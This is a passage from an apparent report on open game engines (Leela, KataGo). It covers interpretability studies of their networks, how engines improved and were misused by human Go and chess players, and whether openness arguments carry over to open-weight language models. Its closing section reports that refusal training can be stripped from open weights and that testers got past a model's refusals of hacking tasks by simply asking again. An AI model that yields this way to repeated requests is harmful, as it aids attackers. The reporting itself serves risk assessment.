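A large community is most useful when training costs more than one team can afford, as it did for Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero. StarCraft II has far more players than Stratego, but a large player base could not make up for slow simulation and restricted testing. Sokota and colleagues needed only a few expert players to test Ataraxos because they could pay for the training themselves.

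## What researchers found inside open chess and Go networks

Anyone with a network's weights can also study how it chooses its moves. For every position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. Only people working with DeepMind could examine AlphaZero's activations, and they published two studies of what its chess network had learned. Outsiders repeated part of the first study on Leela Chess Zero and then investigated new questions, including whether a network can look ahead without search.

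### What DeepMind found in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether a network that had never seen a human game would still represent human chess concepts. They used linear probes, which are simple models that predict a concept, such as the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. If a model this simple predicts the concept well, the layer must contain the information in an accessible form.

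The concepts came largely from the hand-written evaluation rules of conventional engines and ranged from passed pawns to a full evaluation of the position. McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe for every concept at every block of the network and at many checkpoints, to find where in the network and when in training each concept appeared. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the network's input, so the network had computed something relevant to them. Many also emerged at about the same time, early in training, when the network's choice of moves changed abruptly. A second training run developed in much the same way.

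The researchers also tried to predict the value head's output from human concepts. Early in training, the output depended mostly on material, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. The order in which AlphaZero took up and dropped openings did not match the history of human play. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, assessed how AlphaZero's style changed.

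A successful probe establishes only a correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. The network may contain a signal for passed pawns without using it to choose a move. The researchers put two datasets online, one comparing human and AlphaZero moves in opening positions and the other showing the network's activations broken down into simpler components. Readers could explore these results but could not test their own concepts without the network.

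Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked. They represented a concept as a vector v in the activations of one layer and searched for the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

Minimising the sum of absolute values, ‖v‖₁, favours vectors with few non-zero entries, which keeps out irrelevant information. The method uses AlphaZero's search as well as its network, so a concept can represent a plan of several moves. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts containing information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also required each concept to help another network that lacked it choose better moves.

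The researchers then turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including former world champions. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with the rook on h5. AlphaZero instead played its queen to c1, to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying examples with AlphaZero's moves, all four chose its moves more often.

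Four players are enough to show that people can learn such ideas, but the study measured the players' agreement with AlphaZero, not their results in their own games. The evidence that the concepts were new to people is also indirect, because a player may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. Other researchers could give the puzzles to more players, but they could not extract more concepts from AlphaZero.

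### Repeating the probes on Leela

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Patrik Hammersborg and Inga Strümke called the findings on AlphaZero "fundamentally non-reproducible" for outsiders, because the network was private and training another would cost too much. They repeated the probing on Leela's T30 networks, which have AlphaZero's architecture, using 12 checkpoints that the project had published. They tested eight concepts with yes-or-no answers, such as whether the player is in check, and a ninth with random labels as a control. Their score corrects for guessing:

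score = 2 × accuracy − 1

A probe that is right half the time scores 0, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

Leela learned to represent being in check first, and threats to either queen soon afterwards. Pawn concepts were most visible in the earlier layers. Hammersborg and Strümke found a striking similarity to AlphaZero's results, though they judged it by comparing graphs and could not match the two programs' checkpoints exactly. They also used fewer and simpler concepts. The agreement still suggests that the DeepMind result came from the training method rather than something peculiar to one private network.

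Hammersborg and Strümke also used Leela to develop their own method. They trained a copy of the network together with a filter that hides as many pieces from the copy as possible while still letting it predict Leela's moves. In one puzzle with checkmate in a single move, the filter gave little importance to the king under attack. When they moved that king to a less usual square, its importance rose, so the copy had probably been inferring the king's position from the pieces around it. The copy may have learned to do this only because of the filter, so the result is weak evidence about Leela itself.

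### A Hex player that used ideas before its network encoded them

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style Hex player that Andy Jones had trained and published, in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). They chose nine patterns that human players learn, such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and connects the pieces.

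Lovering and colleagues used probes to test whether the network represented each pattern, and compared these probes with others trained on scrambled boards. They also built positions that the program could win only by using the pattern correctly. Across 21 checkpoints, the program began to pass these playing tests before the probes began to improve, as one would expect, since the network learns from the search.

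Patterns that could decide the game at once were clearest in the last layers, and those that mattered later in the game were clearest in the middle layers. The fully trained program could use all the connecting patterns, but in about a quarter of the relevant tests it still filled cells that could no longer affect the result. Such moves do no harm when the game is already won or lost, so good results would not reveal this weakness. Lovering and colleagues did not alter the activations, so they could not say whether the patterns their probes detected caused the program's moves.

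### Checking Leela against perfect play

Chess endgames with few pieces allow a stricter test, because tablebases list the correct result of every position. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller tested two Leela networks on all the three- and four-piece endgames in which a player can go wrong. One network had received only 60 updates since random play, and the other was the best of its series up to May 2021. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Adding up their results for 20.6 million four-piece positions gives these totals:

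| | Network alone | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

The strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak one with a 400-visit search. With search, the strong network played all three-piece endgames perfectly. Without search, the network tended to make more mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions share, perhaps because it had seen fewer such positions in training.

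Search occasionally led the program to a worse move. In one position, a pawn move to d4 won and a king move to b3 only drew. The policy head gave the winning move a slightly higher probability, 35.6% to 34.8%, but the value head rated the drawing move higher, and the search followed it for more than 1,600 visits. The program settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 visits. Haque and colleagues could trace the mistake to the value head because the open program let them record every quantity in the search.

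### Can the network look ahead without search?

Leela's policy head often finds a winning combination in a single pass through the network. It may do this by working out later moves, or by recognising patterns that usually indicate a good move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and five co-authors argued that in some positions the network represents its own future moves and uses them to choose its current move.

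Jenner and colleagues studied a 15-layer Leela transformer with 109 million parameters. It handles each square separately, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time. Leela normally also receives earlier positions from the game, which would have made the experiments awkward, so the team trained it a little further to use only the current position. The network remained as strong.

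They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, did not. This removed many positions that a simple rule of thumb could solve.

In one of these puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook reaches h4 on the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should already affect its decision to play the knight move.

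### Following the knight sacrifice through the network

Activation patching tests this by replacing a small part of the network's calculation. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Change one detail so that the move no longer works. In this puzzle, the change is on h6. The researchers chose changes that brought Leela's probability for the move below 10% but that the small network hardly noticed.
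3. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
4. Run it on the original puzzle again, but in one layer replace the activations for one square with those from the changed position.
5. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls, then repeat for other squares and layers.

In the early layers, replacing the activations had much effect only at h6, as one would expect, since no other square had changed. In the middle layers the important square was h4, where the rook would land two turns later. In the last layers it was g6, the knight's destination.

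The same sequence appeared across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

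They next looked for the route by which information travels from h4 to g6. Patching the outputs of the network's 360 attention heads one at a time pointed to head 12 in layer 12. For each board position, this head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In the example, g6 draws information from h4 through one of these weights. Setting the corresponding weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together usually had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight was less important, so the network presumably has other routes.

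Many other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the rook's move but not easily compute what the rook would attack from h4. In puzzles with longer solutions, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This difference is some of their most persuasive evidence, because the effect of general damage to the network would depend less on which piece was about to move.

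Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move. Given the first move's destination square, the probe compares the activations there with those on each of the 64 squares and picks the best match as the third move's destination. It was right 92% of the time using activations after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. A second probe of the same kind predicts the square the third move starts from.

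### Two explanations of the same activations

These results show that the network contains information about a later move and uses it in many of the selected puzzles, but not that it calculates as a conventional engine does. A network that had learned to recognise this knight sacrifice and rook checkmate as one pattern might also store information on both the squares g6 and h4.

The choice of puzzles does not rule out this explanation. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original Lichess set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Where the squares differed, most effects were weaker, and removing the other 4,095 weights in head 12 did more harm than removing the special one. The destination of the opponent's reply also had no unusual effect, although a player who calculates has to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues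 suggest that the replies in these puzzles were too obvious to matter. They did not identify the exact procedure the network follows or test whether it compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, using about 2,200 longer puzzles for the seventh. Probes could still detect the seventh move's destination, though with low accuracy. In another 609 puzzles, Leela gave two first moves almost equal probability. Disturbing the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. This is evidence that the network weighs alternatives, which the earlier experiments had not tested.

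Cruz also grouped the puzzles by which moves ended on the same square, and the results varied widely between groups. Head 12 in layer 12 was important when the opponent captured on the first move's square, especially before a checkmate, while another head had more effect in positions without checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. This specialisation looks more like a collection of learned patterns than one general method of calculation. But the same head handled similar patterns at the third and fifth moves, which suggests some generality. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

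### Solutions that the last layers discard

Even if the network looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a technique called the logit lens to read off the move Leela Chess Zero would choose after each layer if the contributions of all later layers were switched off. They cite an earlier use of the technique on the Go program Leela Zero. In some puzzles, the move read from a middle layer was the winning one, but the complete network chose another. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that the network solved.

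When the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles, the third move's square again had an unusually large effect. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The network apparently had the same information in both sets but did not always use it.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move. The late layers also gave more weight to king safety and stopping the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that a general tendency to play cautiously, sensible in most games, was overriding the solution. To test this, they shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer so that the network would give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

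This is good evidence that caution contributes, but the intervention did more than restore lost solutions. With the intervention, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 and failed 129 it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These puzzles often require a sacrifice, so bolder play helps, and some of the recovered solutions may have nothing to do with look-ahead. The last layer also improves ordinary play. Without search, the complete network was rated 2,268, and the version that stopped one layer earlier was rated 1,670.

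Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training had taught the network to avoid these moves. They ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so training on such positions would have taught the network to play the solution. In play, the full engine's search usually finds the move too, but it takes longer because the last layer favors other moves.

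The follow-ups do not contradict Jenner and colleagues, who claimed only that the network looks ahead in some positions and selected puzzles it solved for their study. Sandmann and colleagues accept that claim and reproduce much of the evidence. They reject the further inference that finding a procedure inside a network is enough to predict what the network will do. But they interpret the activations in the same way, so their work does not answer the objection about pattern matching.

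### What the researchers needed

None of the outside groups had to train a chess or Hex program from the beginning, and most of the experiments ran on hardware that an individual could buy:

| Study | Network | Main checkpoints | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | Leela T60 | 2 | Titan RTX graphics cards |
| Lovering and colleagues | Jones's Hex player | 21 | RTX 3090, about 24 GPU-hours |
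| Hammersborg and Strümke | Leela T30 | 12 | not stated |
| Jenner and colleagues | Leela T82 | 1 | a fast GPU, about a day |
| Cruz | Leela T82 | 1 | RTX 3070 Ti, two days |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Leela T82 | 1 | two RTX 5090s, two to three days |

The experiments required different kinds of access. Researchers could have counted endgame mistakes with a service that returned only Leela's moves. Probing requires reading the network's activations, and patching requires changing them while the network runs. Jenner and colleagues also had to alter the weights to remove Leela's dependence on earlier positions. Lovering and colleagues, and Hammersborg and Strümke, needed checkpoints that the developers had kept and published so that they could follow learning over time.

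Open code sped up the later studies. Sandmann and colleagues built on the software that Jenner and colleagues released and used puzzles and tournament code from DeepMind's work on chess transformers. They write that their research would have been impossible without these releases.

The dispute over planning and pattern matching continues, although everyone involved can inspect the same weights. Cruz proposes testing the network on positions absent from its training data, or on chess with slightly different rules, where memorised patterns should help less. Leela's training games are public, so researchers can check whether a test position appeared in them.

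## What players did with open engines: study and cheating

Leela Zero and KataGo let any player with a good graphics card play an opponent stronger than the best humans and have it analyze their games. Professional Go players have made measurably better moves since such programs appeared. Some Go and chess players have also used engines to cheat.

### How much professionals improved

The longest record comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. In each position KataGo chose its own move, and the researchers scored the human's move as

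100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player scores 97. Scores stayed almost flat for 66 years and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also found the first move in each game that led to a sequence no earlier game in their database contained. As the database grows, this move should come later and later, but after 2016 and 2017 it began to come earlier. Its quality changed too. Their regression gives these average scores, measured against ordinary moves before the arrival of strong programs:

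| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Professionals used to lose about 0.6 percentage points when they left known sequences, and now lose about 0.1. The figures can't show whether trying new moves made players better or better players felt free to try them, and Shin and colleagues leave the question open.

Memorising the engine's moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the rest still showed the improvement. Some of the remaining moves may have been an engine's second choice, also memorised, but quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well, and 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

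*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) covers a shorter period in more detail, using Leela Zero to judge the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. It dates the change to February 2017, when Pascutto updated his older program, Leela, with a neural network similar to AlphaGo's. Before then, the average move lowered the player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, this loss was 0.756 points smaller, or about 31%. Moves that lost ten points or more became a third less common.

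Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. The gap between the age groups had been steady before February 2017, which suggests that the change was not just teenagers' normal improvement with age. Players at every level gained, with the bottom deciles cutting their losses by up to 49% and the top decile by up to 45%. Choi and colleagues had no data on who used an engine, so they used age as a rough substitute. Older players who also studied with engines make the measured difference smaller than the true difference between engine users and non-users.

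### Watching AlphaGo or running an engine

February 2017 is a poor date for separating the effect of a public program from that of AlphaGo, because Tencent's Fine Art began beating champions online that month and DeepMind published 50 of AlphaGo's games against itself in May. Choi and colleagues describe the updated Leela as stronger than the best professional. This is doubtful because Leela Zero, which overtook Leela within a few months of its own launch, was still making amateurish mistakes in April 2018.

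Their own figures suggest that most of the gain came later. They fitted a straight line to the improvement after February 2017. Relative to the earlier trend, the gain in quarter t of their data is

−1.007 + 0.116 × t

This comes to 0.15 points in the spring of 2017 (t = 10), 0.39 at the end of that year, just after Leela Zero appeared, and 1.31 at the end of 2019. A straight line can't show exactly when a change began, but players evidently kept improving for years after seeing AlphaGo's games.

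*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used Leela Zero to judge 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals before, between and after two events: AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and Leela Zero's release in October 2017. Move quality hardly changed between the two events and improved clearly after Leela Zero's release.

They attribute this to what players could see. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, and professionals argued over the reasons for them. Leela Zero's code was open, so developers could build study tools on it, such as Lizzie. These show the program's candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning with each, and the predicted continuation. A player who disagrees can try another move and see how the program responds.

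South Korea's compulsory military service supplied a comparison group. Players who were in the army when the programs appeared had little time to study and no powerful computer, and their moves did not improve. The table gives the extra improvement among players who were not serving, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors:

| Period | Extra improvement, in percentage points | 95% interval |
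|---|---|---|
| Between AlphaGo's win and Leela Zero | 0.08 | −0.18 to 0.34 |
| After Leela Zero | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.46 |

Army life itself is an unlikely explanation, because players who served before AlphaGo showed no significant loss of quality. The evidence favours engines that players could run themselves, but the two intervals overlap widely, so AlphaGo's games could have had an effect as large as the later one. The evidence also doesn't separate access to an engine from the openness of its code, and a closed program with the same display might have taught players just as much.

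### More complicated games

Professional games have also become more entangled. To measure this, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, divide each position into groups of stones and contested areas, and use KataGo to estimate who will own each one. They then place a stone at a random empty point and record how the estimates change. After many repetitions, they assign a strong link to regions whose estimates tend to change together, especially if the regions are close to each other.

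The "tension" of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If five regions are all linked to one another with strength 1, the tension is 4. If the regions are linked only in separate pairs, again with strength 1, the tension is 1. High tension means that a single move can affect much of the board.

In samples of about 150 professional games per four-year period, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its pre-2008 level. Better play in general can't explain the rise, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues attribute it to learning from AI, and note that early search programs such as Crazy Stone appeared shortly before it began. That link is weak, because those programs were far below professional level, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professionals' moves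 after a new version of Crazy Stone came out in 2015. Something else probably started the trend, and stronger engines may then have accelerated it.

The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that people have learned to handle this complexity. Tension peaks in the middle of the game, and human error rates in balanced positions still climb through that phase. Shin and colleagues had found that, up to March 2020, nearly all the gains were in the first 50 moves, with no visible improvement in moves 51 to 140 compared with play before AlphaGo.

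### Accusations and rulings

A player can also use the same programs to choose moves during a game. In 2018 Israel's team protested about an online game in the European team championship between its player Reem Ben David and Carlo Metta of Italy. On March 25, Pandanet (2018), the Go server that hosts the championship, published the referee's finding that Metta had used Leela. Under Pandanet's *Decision* (2018), Metta forfeited all his games in that season's top league and could not play in that championship or the next.

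An appeals commission reversed the decision on May 18. In Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal*, the commission wrote that Metta's results were exceptional enough to explain the suspicion and that the referee had acted in good faith. But the Italian appeal had exposed weaknesses in the analysis, and the commission did not consider it proven that Metta had broken any rule. It advised the European Go Federation to consider having players record themselves on camera.

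The accusation relied on how often Metta's moves were among Leela's top choices. Go players examined this kind of evidence on the forum Life in 19x19. One of them, jlt, in *Decision*, considered an honest player who has an 89% chance of matching Leela on each move. The chance of exactly 49 matches in 50 moves is then

50 × 0.89⁴⁹ × 0.11 ≈ 0.018

The first three rounds of the championship had 60 games, so about one such result would occur by luck. But the chance depends heavily on the assumed rate, and falls to about one in 5,600 if the rate is 80% instead of 89%. Honest players' rates also vary with the position, since some moves are so obvious that a strong player and an engine will both find them.

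Another user in *Decision* checked Metta's game against Andrey Kulkov, a former European champion. Metta matched one of Leela's top three choices on 43 of 50 moves, and Kulkov did so on 40. Kulkov matched Leela's first choice more often, on 34 moves to Metta's 31. The comparison shows that a high match rate is weak evidence of cheating by itself, though it does not settle what happened in the game against Ben David.

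Kim Eun-ji was 13 and the youngest professional in Korea when she played an online tournament game on September 29, 2020. Park (2020) reported in *Go player cheated using AI* that her opponent accused her of cheating and she later admitted using an AI program. On November 20 the Korea Baduk Association suspended her for one year. Lim reports in *'Genius Baduk Girl' Kim Eun-ji Suspended for 1 Year for Cheating* that the association found she had violated both its player regulations and its code of ethics.

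Players can cheat even in person. Lee's *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment* reports that a player at a qualifying tournament for professionals secretly filmed the board for an accomplice running a Go program nearby. In July 2020 a Seoul court treated this as fraud and sentenced the player to one year in prison with two years' probation, plus 120 hours of community service.

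The international chess federation, FIDE, sanctioned the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko in March 2025 over alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship. FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025) is the ruling on his appeal. FIDE's Fair Play Commission also appealed because it was dissatisfied with some of the findings and with the penalty, and FIDE announced that the appeal panel had strengthened the sanctions.

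Individual rulings give little idea of how common engine use is online. Shin and colleagues cite figures from Chess.com, which in 2020 was closing more than 500 accounts a day for using an engine. By then it had caught almost half a million cases, including nearly 400 involving titled players, 42 of them grandmasters. Chess.com made these decisions itself, without hearings, and the totals depend on how many people play and how well the site detects cheating.

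### Using the engines to detect cheating

Referees and researchers look for cheating with the same kind of engine that players use to cheat. Shin and colleagues ran Leela Zero on 52 of Kim's professional games. In the game in which she cheated, her first 50 moves were on average 1.02 percentage points of win probability worse than the program's choices, compared with 2.35 points in her other games. Her moves were also more consistent in the assisted game.

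The researchers already knew which game to look for. Their result shows that engine use can leave a measurable trace, but not how many honest games would look equally suspicious. An organiser who screens thousands of games needs to know this, because even a small error rate would produce many false accusations. The medians, 0.60 and 0.75, were also much closer than the averages, so much of the difference came from the serious mistakes she made when playing alone.

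Public access to the engine also helps players accused of cheating. Anyone could download Leela and repeat the analysis of Metta's games with other settings or other opponents. Outsiders would have found it much harder to challenge the referee's conclusions if he had relied on a program that only the organisers could run.

### Why the Pluribus code stayed private

Pluribus, the program that beat professionals at six-player poker, raised the same problem with money directly at stake. Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, published a description and pseudocode in *Science* in 2019 but withheld the code. They said that people play poker commercially and that the risk of releasing the code outweighed the benefits. A finished program could have played for money on many accounts at once or advised a person during a game.

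The developers put the cost of training at less than $150 in rented computing, so cost offered little protection, but they withheld the engineering.

Poker players already had other tools. PioSolver, which calculates near-optimal strategies for a given hand, had been on sale since 2015. The subscription service GTO Wizard now offers ready-made solutions, and TexasSolver is free and open source. Players use these programs mainly to study between games. The programs are less complete than Pluribus. TexasSolver, for example, handles only two players, and only after the first shared cards are on the table. Keeping Pluribus's code private therefore probably delayed ready-made six-player bots more than it limited other computer assistance.

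### What would have happened without open engines

In chess, open engines probably caused little of the cheating. Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006, two years before the Stockfish project began. Anyone willing to pay for a chess program could already get better advice than a grandmaster's. Stockfish was free, which may have tempted more casual players to cheat, but it's impossible to tell how many from Chess.com's figures.

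Openness made more difference in Go, where the older programs on sale were much weaker than professionals. In 2018, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo provided free programs that could play at professional strength or better on home computers. But several companies already had comparable programs, and some would probably have sold them within a few years, so openness added to the harm in Go mostly by making access earlier and cheaper. The accusation against Metta did not involve even this added harm, because it concerned Leela, a free program that predates Leela Zero.

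A company that runs an engine only on its own servers can record the positions players submit or block access during a tournament. It loses that control once people can run the program on their own computers, whether they bought it or downloaded it for free. Whether players can run an engine themselves may therefore matter more for cheating than whether its code is open.

For the same reason, open engines don't deserve all the credit for better play. Professionals could also have studied with closed programs, as China's national team did with Fine Art. Players outside such teams gained the most from free engines, because they could study with a program about as strong as the closed ones without needing a company's permission.

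## Whether the lessons apply to general-purpose AI models

The game projects support an argument for releasing AI systems openly. Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero independently confirmed that DeepMind's method works, KataGo made training far cheaper, and outsiders could study how Leela's networks choose their moves. Each part of this argument is weaker for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because they cost far more to train, no single measure captures how good they are, and they can do harm outside a game.

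Most of the debate is about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers often keep the training data and code private.

### Cost and measurement

KataGo's 19-day training run used the equivalent of 1.4 years on one V100 GPU. At the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, that is at most 5.5 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, at least 600 times KataGo's total. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, at least 12,000 times KataGo's total. One person with an employer's spare GPUs can't repeat runs of that size, so independent confirmation at full scale has to come from other large developers.

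Cheaper training methods are worth more for general-purpose models than for Go programs because general-purpose models are so expensive to train. But these methods also help people who want to use a model for fraud or hacking, which was not a concern with Go programs.

It is also harder to confirm that a re-implemented language model matches the original. Researchers can find out which of two Go programs is stronger by playing them against each other, but one language model may be better than another at mathematics and worse at programming. A model's score on a public test may also be too high if its training data included the test questions.

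### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

The closest recent parallel to the AlphaZero projects began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper but not the training code or data. DeepSeek reported in the paper that a language model could learn to reason this way through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and no examples of human reasoning.

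For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program gives each one a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

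Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the idea on a model with three billion parameters. Their project, TinyZero, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, and the computing cost less than $30. This showed only that the idea works on a small task with a model much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started a project called Open R1 to rebuild the missing code and data. Its first step was to train smaller models on answers that R1 had written, which doesn't test how R1 itself learned.

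In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University used a system called DAPO to make a more direct comparison. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after applying its method to a 32-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The DAPO team started from the same model, but its first attempt reached only 30%. After several changes, including skipping problems where the model's answers were all right or all wrong, it reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. Like Minigo's developers, the team had to work out details that the original paper had left out, and it then published its code and data.

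These projects reproduced the main effect on smaller models, but later experiments made it harder to interpret. Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere gave a Qwen mathematics model random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so part of the improvement seems to come from abilities that Qwen models already had. The reproductions also differed from Leela Zero, which started from random weights. They all started from a model that a company had already trained at great expense, and none repeated R1's training at full size.

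### Marginal risk and the case for structured access

The harm that strong game engines did was mostly cheating, and even then the developers of Pluribus chose to withhold their code. To judge the harm from general-purpose models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed looking at marginal risk. This is the harm that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as a web search. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds little, however alarming its answers look. The assessment has six steps:

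1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for programs that search software for security holes, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users can adapt an open image model to a particular person, run it on a laptop or phone and bypass its safeguards.

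As its authors acknowledge, the method cannot weigh the harm of a release against its benefits, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline also matters. If ten releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 2% over what was possible just before, each increase looks negligible, but together they raise it by about 22%.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had taken a more cautious position a few months earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that open release had brought net benefits for most software and AI, but argued that some highly capable models might soon pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not release such models openly, at least at first. They also looked for other ways to get the same benefits, such as structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights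 and decides who may use the model and how. For example, ordinary users might get only the model's answers, while approved researchers examine its activations.

Kapoor and colleagues counted Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks among the incomplete studies because it did not show that open models would add to the existing risk. That objection was reasonable in 2024, but their own low risk rating for security holes assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing in 2023. Test results are not evidence of actual attacks, but these are a good reason to repeat the assessment.

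### Why a release can't be undone

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user. But KataGo's developers can fix a weakness only in new networks, so anyone who still runs an older network is left with the weakness.

Go players have a reason to download the improved version of a program. A person who uses a language model to write fraudulent messages has a reason to avoid a new version that refuses more requests, and can keep the old copy or remove the new one's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because they got past its occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again.

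Licences offer little help. Stockfish's developers had to sue to enforce theirs, even against a single, identifiable company. Developers also can't easily limit a release to approved users. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, whose weights spread in March 2023 beyond the researchers Meta had approved.

Users also find ways around the safeguards on closed models, but the developer can then change the safeguard, block the user or withdraw the model.

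### How far behind open models are

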